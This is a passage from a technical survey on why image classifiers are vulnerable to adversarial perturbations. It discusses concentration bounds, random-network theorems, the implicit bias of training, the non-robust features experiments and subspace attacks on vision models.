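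These problems make the exact values of λ and their growth uncertain, but they hardly affect the conclusion about the cube bound. The bound is informative at γ = 0.001 only if λ is about 0.003 or less. For λ to be that small even at 32 × 32, where the images outnumber the dimensions ten to one, the sides of the seed boxes would have to be 2.2 times as long on average.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues go further and conclude that localization violates the assumptions of concentration-based theorems in general. That is too broad, because the theorems about classifiers with a non-zero error rate place no limit on the density. A Gaussian class with independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, occupies a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional cube, but by the isoperimetric inequality, a 1% error rate still puts at least half of the class within 0.023 of an error. Prescott, Zhang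 and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that for a Gaussian with unequal variances, the exact guarantee against ℓ2 attacks depends only on the largest standard deviation in any direction, so shrinking the spread in all the other directions reduces the volume without changing the guarantee.

### Attacks at higher resolutions

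Because the cube bound is inconclusive for these images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks. They used four network designs and four forms of training or defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. Combining these with three datasets and four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 gave 192 models. For each image that a model classified correctly, they used a gradient attack to search for the smallest change that caused a misclassification. They then recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to cause misclassification of 90% of these images.

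As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, this figure for the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 15 for seeds, 6 for foods and more than 20 for image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality.

The size of the effect depends on how we measure a small change. The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is √(γd), and d grows 39-fold from the lowest resolution to the highest. The table shows the results on seeds for an ordinarily trained classifier built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions.

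| Resolution | Mean squared change (γ) | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 128 × 128 | 9.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 256 × 256 | 3.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 400 × 400 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The mean squared change falls tenfold, while the ℓ2 length roughly doubles. These changes are so small that saving the altered image in an ordinary file would round most of them away.

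The length increases whenever γ falls by less than a factor of 39. It increased for all 16 food classifiers and for the most robust models on every dataset. The length needed against the most robust food classifier rose from 2.0 to 5.2. But for seven of the 16 classifiers of image generators, both γ and the length fell. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the length fell from 0.29 to 0.16, so this network became easier to attack by either measure.

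If the larger images had only duplicated existing pixels, the perturbation's ℓ2 length would have grown by a factor of 6.25, much more than a doubling. Higher resolution therefore made the CLIP-based classifier easier to attack per pixel, but harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget.

Another reason the CLIP-based classifier is a poor test of dimension is that it resizes every input to 224 × 224 pixels before the network processes it. The network therefore receives the same number of values and nearly the same picture whether the input is 256 × 256 or 400 × 400. Between these two sizes, γ halves but the length of the change rises by only 7%, so most of the fall in γ comes from dividing a similar total change among 2.4 times as many values. The other three designs lack this fixed resizing step, so they provide better evidence that resolution matters.

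Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested attacks that must produce a particular wrong label. Against the most robust seed classifiers, these attacks needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of attacks that could produce any wrong label at 64 × 64, and 2.25 times at 400 × 400. For image generators, the ratio did not decline steadily, and was 3.5 at 64 × 64 and 3.9 at 400 × 400. They proved that the ratio approaches 1 as d grows, but the proof requires the region with each label to keep a fixed share of the cube as d grows. It also requires a bounded density, which their own volume estimates contradict.

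### Searching for errors that few images are close to

Concentration can also be estimated without measuring volume. For a given error rate, the task is to find the set of errors with the fewest images within the attacker's budget. If most images are that close even to this set, every classifier with that error rate is vulnerable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate this from a finite dataset in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the test images that were in this error region or within the attacker's budget of it.

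Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead, using directions in which the images vary a lot. If a classifier misclassified only the brightest images, for example, an attacker would have to brighten most images considerably to cause an error. The table compares the regions that the two methods found with the errors of adversarially trained networks from 2018.

| Source of the errors | MNIST, ℓ∞ budget 0.3: share in error, without and with an attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255: share in error, without and with an attack |
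|---|---|---|
| Region outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.15%, 7.24% | 5.94%, 18.13% |
| Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 1.25%, 1.75% | 5.22%, 6.28% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.20%, 10.70% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

The CIFAR-10 network made more errors to begin with, so Mahloujifar and colleagues also looked for a region of similar size. They found one that contained 14.22% of the images and grew to 29.21%, still far below the network's 52.96%. On MNIST, a similar comparison gave 8.28% against the network's 10.70%, which suggested that the network was close to the limit, but the half-spaces showed that a much lower robust error was possible.

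Tests on artificial data confirm that the earlier search method was weak. Prescott and colleagues ran both methods on samples from a 784-dimensional Gaussian, for which the exact answer is known. For an error region with 5% probability and perturbations of up to one standard deviation, the minimum adversarial risk is 25.95%. Their method estimated it at 26.37%, and the earlier one at 89.75%.

Both searches can only overestimate how concentrated the data are, since a better region may exist. They can therefore show that concentration does not force a high robust error, but they cannot show that it does. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the networks' vulnerability on these datasets. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) instead estimates the limits for MNIST and ImageNet from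 trained image generators. Prescott and colleagues point out that such estimates apply to the generated images, which may differ from real ones.

A classifier that someone can train may not have a robust error region. The classifier in these arguments errs on exactly the inputs in a chosen region. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that no ordinary learner would make such errors. For two Gaussian classes, the most robust region is a half-space far out on the side of one class, where the inputs are easiest to classify. Real classifiers make more of their errors on ambiguous inputs near the boundary.

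Zhang and Evans therefore took account of how people label the images, using CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another label is equally popular, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. The score averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the errors of leading robust networks.

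Zhang and Evans then searched only for error regions with an average score of at least 0.17. At a budget of 8/255 and an error rate of at least 8%, the highest robust accuracy they found was about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best network at the time, with a similar error rate, reached 66%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has since reached 73.71% with an error rate of 6.32%. For error rates near 5%, Zhang and Evans put the limit at about 91%, so a considerable gap probably remains. These limits are unproven, and a better search could raise them, as happened with the half-spaces.

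Ambiguous images explain only a small part of the gap. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Most of the excluded images had been robust errors, but those errors were only about 4% of the network's total. Neither concentration nor ambiguous labels explain why so many clear images are a small perturbation away from a trained network's errors.

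## Neural networks with random weights and networks trained by gradient descent

If the distribution of photographs does not force errors so close to clear images, the cause may be the networks themselves or how people train them. An untrained network is the easiest to analyse because its weights are still random numbers from a distribution that its designer chose.

### A random linear function

If a linear score w·x has a weight vector w of length 1 that points in a random direction, then in high dimension d, w is nearly perpendicular to any given input, and the score is typically only about ‖x‖/√d. Moving the input a distance t against w lowers the score by t, so a change of about ‖x‖/√d brings the input to the boundary, and a slightly longer one flips the sign. This distance is 1.8% of the input's length at d = 3,072 and 0.26% at d = 150,528. As in the linearity argument, the change can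 be this small because the input has no systematic relation to the weights.

### From linear functions to random networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. If the weights are independent Gaussians and the neurons have no thresholds, the gradient of this function points in a nearly random direction. The argument for a random linear function then applies, provided that the attack switches few neurons.

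Changing an input by 1.8% of its length turns it by at most about one degree. A one-degree turn in a direction unrelated to the weights switches only about 0.6% of the neurons in the first layer on or off. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends this argument to several layers and shows that the gradient stays almost constant in a ball around the input that is large enough to contain the attack. One step along the gradient then flips the sign of the output.

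*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) dropped that condition for networks with one hidden layer but still needed an upper limit on that layer's width, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be robust.

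Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, showed that a small step along the gradient fools a random network with probability approaching 1, for almost any activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output). The state of the hidden neurons at an input x depends on the first-layer weights only through the weighted sums at x. Given these sums, the parts of the weights perpendicular to x are still independent Gaussian numbers, so the gradient is a random vector plus a small component along x. Montanari and Wu then show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas Bartlett and colleagues had to prove this for a whole ball around x. Their most general theorem gives no rate at which the success probability approaches 1, and it assumes inputs of length about √d, where d is the input dimension.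 The length matters if, for example, each neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1, because a much shorter input then activates no neurons and small changes to it have no effect.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration of measure to such networks with random weights. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. Studying a random network on a fixed input is therefore equivalent to studying a fixed network on a randomly rotated input. If the activation function is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), negating the input negates the score, so each sign covers at most half of the rotated inputs. By concentration,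 nearly all of these inputs are close to a point where the score changes sign. The argument relies on concentration in the weights rather than the images, so it holds whether or not natural images are localized.

Daniely's theorem shows that an attack exists but not how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step finds an attack of order ‖x‖/√d in random convolutional networks with smooth activations. They note that this is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

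| Result | Activation | Depth | Width | Method that finds the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham | ReLU | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU or smooth | One hidden layer | Below about exp(d^0.24) for ReLU, less than exponential in d for smooth | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Fixed | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
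| Montanari and Wu | Almost any | One or more hidden layers | Any width that grows with d | One gradient step |
| Daniely, odd activations | Odd | Any | Any | None |
| Daniely, ReLU | ReLU | Fixed | Number of channels well above the logarithm of the input size | None |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth | Fixed | Number of channels may not grow much between layers | One gradient step |

Any such proof needs some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so an attacker can barely change its output. Nobody has determined how sensitivity declines between the depths the proofs cover and this one.

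The conditions also exclude most networks of practical size. Bartlett and colleagues' proof requires the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network meets this condition, so the theorem describes a limit and gives no guarantee for a particular network. Daniely's distance depends on the number of channels at each position, not on the number of pixels. For a photograph, which has three colour channels, his bound exceeds the length of the input itself. Daniely and Mehalel's bound uses the full input size, but its condition on the channels does not appear to allow typical image networks, which go from three channels to dozens in their first layer.

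The weights of a random network are unrelated to any labels, whereas training is supposed to align them with the data so that the score at a typical input is far from zero. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour that makes random ones fragile.

### Training that prefers the fragile network

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, and the training procedure determines which fit it reaches. The procedure's tendency to reach some fits rather than others is called its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies this bias in ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

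Earlier theorems describe where gradient flow leads under the logistic or exponential loss. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. It approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

minimize the sum of squared weights, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

For a linear classifier without a threshold, solving this problem also places the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs. But in a network with hidden neurons, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from those inputs.

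Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs. Input i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs belong to each class. They compare two networks that have one neuron per input and fit these data perfectly. In the robust network, every neuron has a threshold that keeps it off for all inputs except its own. In the fragile network, the neurons have no thresholds, so each input lies exactly at the switching point of all the other neurons. The table adds a third network, with one neuron per class that adds up the evidence for all the inputs of that class. The table uses d = 3,072, so each input has length 55.4. The table's sums include the thresholds, and the two layers are scaled to make each sum as small as possible without changing the output.

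| Network | Sum of squared weights | ℓ2 change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, with thresholds | 6,148 | At least 27.7 |
| One neuron per input, without thresholds | 111 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, without thresholds | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The robust network has by far the largest weights, so a preference for small weights favors the fragile networks. The attacker makes a tiny change to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to the other class, and the fragile networks' responses to these changes add up. The same mechanism operates in the shift model, but here a robust alternative exists.

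Vardi and colleagues prove the general result for m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with a fixed share in each class. Some network withstands changes of order √d, but every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width, is vulnerable to a change of order √(d/m). The attack adds the same vector to every training input in one class and subtracts it from every training input in the other. This vector depends only on the training data, so the attack works on every network that gradient flow might reach.

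The theorem covers only the training inputs, and only small training sets. For inputs in random directions, the number of examples can be at most about √d, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments with random inputs and labels, Vardi and colleagues found that the effect persisted well beyond this limit, with up to d^1.5 training examples and d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples were at or near the smallest margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answer on all of those. The perturbation size was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

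### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With about k training examples, up to a logarithmic factor, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. If neither class is rare, this network is vulnerable to a perturbation of order √(d/k), although a network with one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold, is also accurate and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

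The trained network is less robust because it responds to changes in more directions. Near an input from one cluster, the robust network responds only to changes along that cluster's centre, while the trained network responds to changes along all k centres, like a linear classifier that sums the centres, each multiplied by its ±1 label. When the clusters are tight, even giving each input the label of its nearest training example is more robust than using the trained network, although both methods are accurate.

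This fragility depends on having many nearly perpendicular clusters, but not on the network's width or a shortage of data. The conditions are strict at realistic sizes. With exactly perpendicular centres and noise of total length about 1, they allow 9 clusters at d = 3,072 and about 300 at d = 150,528. With noise as long as the centres, even two clusters require d to be well over a million. The proof also does not cover deeper networks, convolution or training that stops early. Richardson and Weiss's convolutional network, which falls outside this theory, was also much more fragile than the known optimal rule for its data.

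### Changing the activation function

The bias towards fragile networks also depends on the form of the neurons. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, use a similar model with K clusters, whose centres are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. They replace the ReLU response to an input x with

max(w·x, 0)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU response by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that averages 50 clusters has a cosine of only 0.14 with each centre. With p = 3, its response to an input at one of those centres is therefore 50 times weaker than with an ordinary ReLU, while a neuron that points at a single centre loses nothing there. Training thus has a reason to give each cluster its own neurons.

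Separate neurons make the classifier robust when p is at least 2. Suppose an attacker spreads a change of length t evenly over the 50 centres of the other class. The neurons' combined response is

50 × (t/√50)^p.

For p = 1 this is 7.1t, so a small change is enough. For p = 3 it is t³/7.1, and spreading the change no longer helps.

Min and Vidal prove that, when the noise is small enough, the rule based on class averages fails under a change of size about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, while the rule with separate neurons and p ≥ 2 withstands changes of up to about 0.71. With 100 clusters, these distances are 10% and 71% of the length of a cluster centre. The theorem covers only classifiers that they wrote down explicitly. They conjecture that gradient flow reaches the robust one when p is at least 3 and the initial weights are small, and they support this with a partial analysis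 and experiments. If p is too large, the neurons hardly respond to any input and training stalls. On real datasets, their modified networks with one hidden layer were much more robust than ordinary ReLU networks, but Min and Vidal did not extend the theory to deep networks.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves, in a related setting, that gradient descent makes each hidden neuron of an ordinary network a weighted average of the useful features. Together with Min and Vidal's calculation, this suggests that the fragility of these models comes from the combination of training method and activation function, not from gradient descent alone.

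### Using only a compressed feature

A network can also be fragile because it uses only a small part of the difference between the classes. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare networks with a rule they treat as optimal, which picks the class of the nearest training input. They show that, for inputs of dimension d, a network can be only 1/√d as robust as this rule.

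Their simplest example has d training inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, each with its own class. Any two inputs are about √(2d) apart, so the nearest-input rule withstands changes of up to about √(2d)/2, or 39 at d = 3,072. If a linear network gives each training input a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others, the weights for class i must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 inputs, which leaves only one possible direction. Input i has length √d, but its component in that direction is a single standard Gaussian variable, typically about 1 in size. A change with a root-mean-square length of 1 is therefore enough to make another class's score equal the correct one's, however large d is.

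The scores of exactly 0 cause this fragility. Another linear rule uses each training input as the weights for its class. It gives the wrong classes small but nonzero scores and still labels every training input correctly. This rule withstands nearly as large a change as the nearest-input rule. Ordinary classification training only requires the correct score to be the highest, so experiments are needed to determine whether it produces compression.

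Gao and colleagues also study a two-class problem with 2^d inputs of the form x = Az, where A is a random Gaussian matrix and z is a list of d signs, the last of which is the label. Inputs of opposite classes are at least a constant times √d apart. But a linear network that outputs the label exactly again uses only one compressed direction, and a change of constant length is enough to make it misclassify.

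They trained linear networks on this problem with d = 12. Of 50 training runs, 20 classified every training input correctly, and 18 of these found nearly the predicted direction. These 18 networks averaged 36% of the optimal rule's robustness by Gao and colleagues' measure, compared with a predicted 33%. But the prediction can fail when training finds another direction. In one earlier run, the measure was 78% instead of the predicted 7%.

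The evidence from images is weaker. Gao and colleagues took five MNIST images of a 7 and erased part of each so that it looked like a 1. Their attack needed a perturbation of 25% to 82% of half the distance between the two versions, whereas 1/√784 would be 3.6%. For four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, the attack needed 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound in the set. That distance is a poor estimate of the optimal rule's robustness, because two photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, and an image much closer to the spaniel might still show a hound. These results are consistent with compression but do not establish that it is the "root cause" named in the paper's title.

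### Smooth fitting and the number of parameters

Could larger networks avoid the problem? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower limit on the size that a smooth fit requires. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the output can change relative to a change in the input. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise level allows for the true rule, then L is at least of order

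√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, for inputs of length about 1 from a concentrated distribution. Keeping L at a constant level therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as the n that are typically enough to fit the labels at all.

Roughly, the argument starts with one fixed function. By concentration, its value at a random input varies by only about L/√d. It therefore matches one noisy label by chance with probability about e^(−d/L²), and n labels with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so we can expect one of them to fit all n labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

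CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd ≈ 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fitted noisy labels would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. The product nd, and therefore this bound, would be lower if the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 effective dimensions. The law of robustness also requires noise in the labels, and clear photographs have little label noise.

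A large Lipschitz constant shows that a network's function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from typical inputs. Bartlett and colleagues note that this does not explain why attacks are so common and so easy to find. Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. In Frei and colleagues' model, gradient flow reaches a fragile network at every width, including widths at which a robust network exists.

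### Robust rules that efficient algorithms cannot find

Changing the training method may not always make a classifier robust. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing time. They then construct a two-class task in which a simple linear rule is easy to learn and classifies unaltered inputs accurately. A rule that withstands large perturbations also exists and can be learned from few examples with unlimited computing time, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn one that withstands even small perturbations.

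A statistical-query algorithm uses averages rather than individual examples. Each query returns the average of any chosen function over the data distribution, with a small error. Gradient descent essentially works this way, since each step uses an average gradient over many examples. In Bubeck and colleagues' task, the robust difference between the classes lies along one hidden direction, and the answer to any query is almost the same for nearly all possible directions. The number of queries needed to find the right direction therefore grows exponentially with the dimension.

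The proof does not rule out algorithms that use individual examples in other ways. Gaussian elimination, for instance, solves some problems that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can. Bubeck and colleagues also designed the task to be hard, and nobody has shown that photographs share its structure. The barrier applies only to learning the robust rule, which anyone who knows the hidden direction can apply quickly.

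## Measurements on trained image classifiers

Experiments on trained networks can help distinguish between the explanations. If networks are fragile because they rely on weak but real evidence, adversarial perturbations should contain some of that evidence. If they are fragile because of errors in the learned weights, the perturbations should be mostly noise.

### Training on relabelled adversarial images

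Ilyas and colleagues directly tested whether adversarial perturbations contain evidence about the incorrect class they cause a classifier to predict. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated under the worst allowed perturbation. They call useful features that lose this correlation "non-robust".

Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard deep image network, and chose a target class for each training image. They then perturbed each image so that the network assigned it to the target class, and changed its label to match. For example, a photograph of a dog, changed faintly so that the network classified it as a cat, was relabelled "cat". Nearly all of these labels look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

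The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad classes. One version of the experiment used random targets, and the other gave each class a fixed target, such as "cat" for every dog image.

| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
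| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score 58% if the test set has equally many images from each of the 203 original classes, because "dog" covers 118 of them. But the relabelled training sets do not favour that answer, so this strategy cannot easily explain the results.

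Fixed targets make a harder test because the visible content of each training image predicts its new label perfectly, and a network that learned only this connection would get every ordinary test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 means that the network also learned patterns in the perturbations that help to classify ordinary images.

The same experiment supports the idea that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same weak features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50. The designs that then scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50 when they were trained normally.

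### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated training image and altered it until both images produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the label of the image it matched. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way using an ordinary network.

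| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a dataset whose images mostly contain robust features. Ordinary training on these images can produce a partly robust network, and they conclude that vulnerability is a property of the dataset as well as of the training method. However, the images may carry over some of what adversarial training achieved. Networks of other designs gave the same results when trained on the dataset, so it is unlikely that the images simply encode the original network's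 weights. The network trained on the new dataset is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the altered images differ from ordinary test images.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Three replies limit what we can conclude about non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation might contain traces of robust features, such as a faint version of a shape that people also use. In a random-target experiment with 88% accuracy, Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5% accuracy. This explanation is harder to apply to the fixed-target experiment, because the much stronger robust features in the original image indicate a different class.

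In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. Training on them did not produce a good classifier for ordinary images. Some attacks therefore exploit flaws of a particular network rather than evidence in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use.

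*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether robust and non-robust features are separate. In its experiments, the non-robust features of ordinary networks responded to small patterns that usually occur with larger patterns people can interpret. On this reading, a network might respond to a fragment of real dog-fur texture, which an attacker can add without the rest of the dog. The paper used this connection to design targeted attacks that transfer well to other networks.

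A related problem is that Ilyas and colleagues' definition also covers a robust feature mixed with useless noise. They argue that their experiments rule out this case, because networks trained on the relabelled images would then fail on ordinary ones. The limited-data example with 10,000 coordinates shows that they need not fail when the targets are random. In that example, a rule learned from one input is 99.7% accurate although its weights are mostly error. Suppose we change every coordinate of many new inputs by 0.25, moving the rule's score for each input towards a random target, and relabel each input with its target. Averaging these inputs, each multiplied by its new label, recovers the signs of the rule's weights, including the wrong ones. A new rule with these signs as its weights classifies about 98.6% of ordinary inputs correctly, even though each perturbation moves an input only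 about 3% of the way from its class centre to the true boundary.

With fixed targets, the same averaging procedure learns the true difference between the classes in reverse, so it misclassifies almost every ordinary input. The 43.7% result on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the higher 63.3%. Neither number measures how much of a typical perturbation is evidence and how much is error.

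### Boundary tilting and regularization

Tanay and Griffin tested whether overfitting tilts the boundary, using 100 × 100 greyscale images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to use only the right half, so an attacker has to turn that half grey to reach the boundary. This change has length 35, and a person would also place the grey image between the classes.

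They then replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise, which has no correct label. With regularization (a penalty on large weights), the SVM's boundary tilted by only 3° from that of the nearest-centroid rule. Without it, the SVM fitted all the noise images and its boundary tilted by 87°. The resulting perturbations were barely visible and looked like random texture, like those that fool deep networks, even though this classifier is linear.

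On the MNIST digits 3 and 7, the tilt rose from 4° to 83° as the regularization weakened over seven settings. An intermediate setting gave the lowest test error, so some tilt improved accuracy. At the weakest settings, the tilt kept growing but the test error rose.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain how the penalty controls the tilt. The score of a linear classifier is the distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is large, correctly classified examples have such high scores that the training loss nearly ignores them, and training concentrates on the misclassified ones. If ‖w‖ is small, nearly every example still contributes to the loss, so training pushes all of them away from the boundary. For two equally common classes with centroids i and j, the average distance of the examples from the boundary, counting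 misclassified ones as negative, is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is the tilt. Going from 4° to 83° reduces this distance to about an eighth.

Tanay and Griffin also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with a weak and a strong penalty on the weights. The test error was 1.6% with the weak penalty and 1.2% with the strong one. On one example of each digit, attacks on the strongly penalized network needed larger perturbations, which also looked more meaningful. Ten images are little evidence. Tanay and Griffin also report that the penalty seems to help less as networks become more nonlinear.

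The penalty can also fail for linear classifiers. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the principal directions of the MNIST images to equal variance, rounding errors had left tiny variances in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified them. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could fool it. Penalizing large weights limits the tilt only if distances in the classifier's input space resemble distances between images, which is rarely true inside a deep network.

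Ilyas and colleagues argue that overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since a pattern that only fits accidents of one training set should not help to classify new images. Richardson and Weiss's experiment with a million generated images is also evidence against overfitting, because their network stayed fragile despite the extra data. Overfitting could still explain perturbations like Nakkiran's, which contain no useful evidence.

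### Attacks restricted to a subspace

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the linear explanation by letting an attacker change only a random subset of each image's pixel values, or change the image only within a random subspace. They ran a standard multi-step gradient attack on a small network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, varying the maximum perturbation size and the number of dimensions k available to the attacker.

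A linear model predicts how the two should trade off. For a score w·x + b, an ℓp attack of size ε on a chosen set of coordinates can reach the boundary when

|w·x + b| ≤ ε ‖w_V‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where w_V contains only the weights of the chosen coordinates. A random set of k out of d coordinates typically has ‖w_V‖_q ≈ (k/d)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q. The success rate should therefore depend on ε and k only through the product ε(k/d)^(1/q). For ℓ2 attacks, this is the √(d/k) rule that Dohmatob and colleagues derived. For ℓ∞ attacks, the budget has to grow by d/k, so an attacker who loses nine tenths of the pixel values needs ten times as much.

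The networks behaved almost exactly this way. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted attack success against this product for each norm, the curves for different values of k nearly coincided. At a fixed budget, success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

These results suggest that trained networks keep much of the nearly linear behaviour that makes random networks easy to attack. They do not explain why the boundary is so close to the images, because the prediction takes the unperturbed score w·x + b as given. Any classifier with a locally flat boundary should show the same trade-off, whether its weights come from weak evidence, estimation errors or random numbers.

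Godfrey and colleagues used Shafahi and colleagues' concentration theorem to derive a different prediction, that the success of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks depends on ε but not on k. The data do not fit this prediction, but Godfrey and colleagues hesitate to call it a contradiction because the theorem gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. The linear formula works less well for ℓ1 attacks, and results from random subspaces do not show how well an attacker could do by choosing the most useful pixels.

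### Features that share dimensions

Adversarial examples might also come from the way networks store features. In a common model of neural networks, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, but it can store more than n features in slightly overlapping directions if most features are absent from most inputs. This is called superposition. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active and they interfere little with each other, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once.

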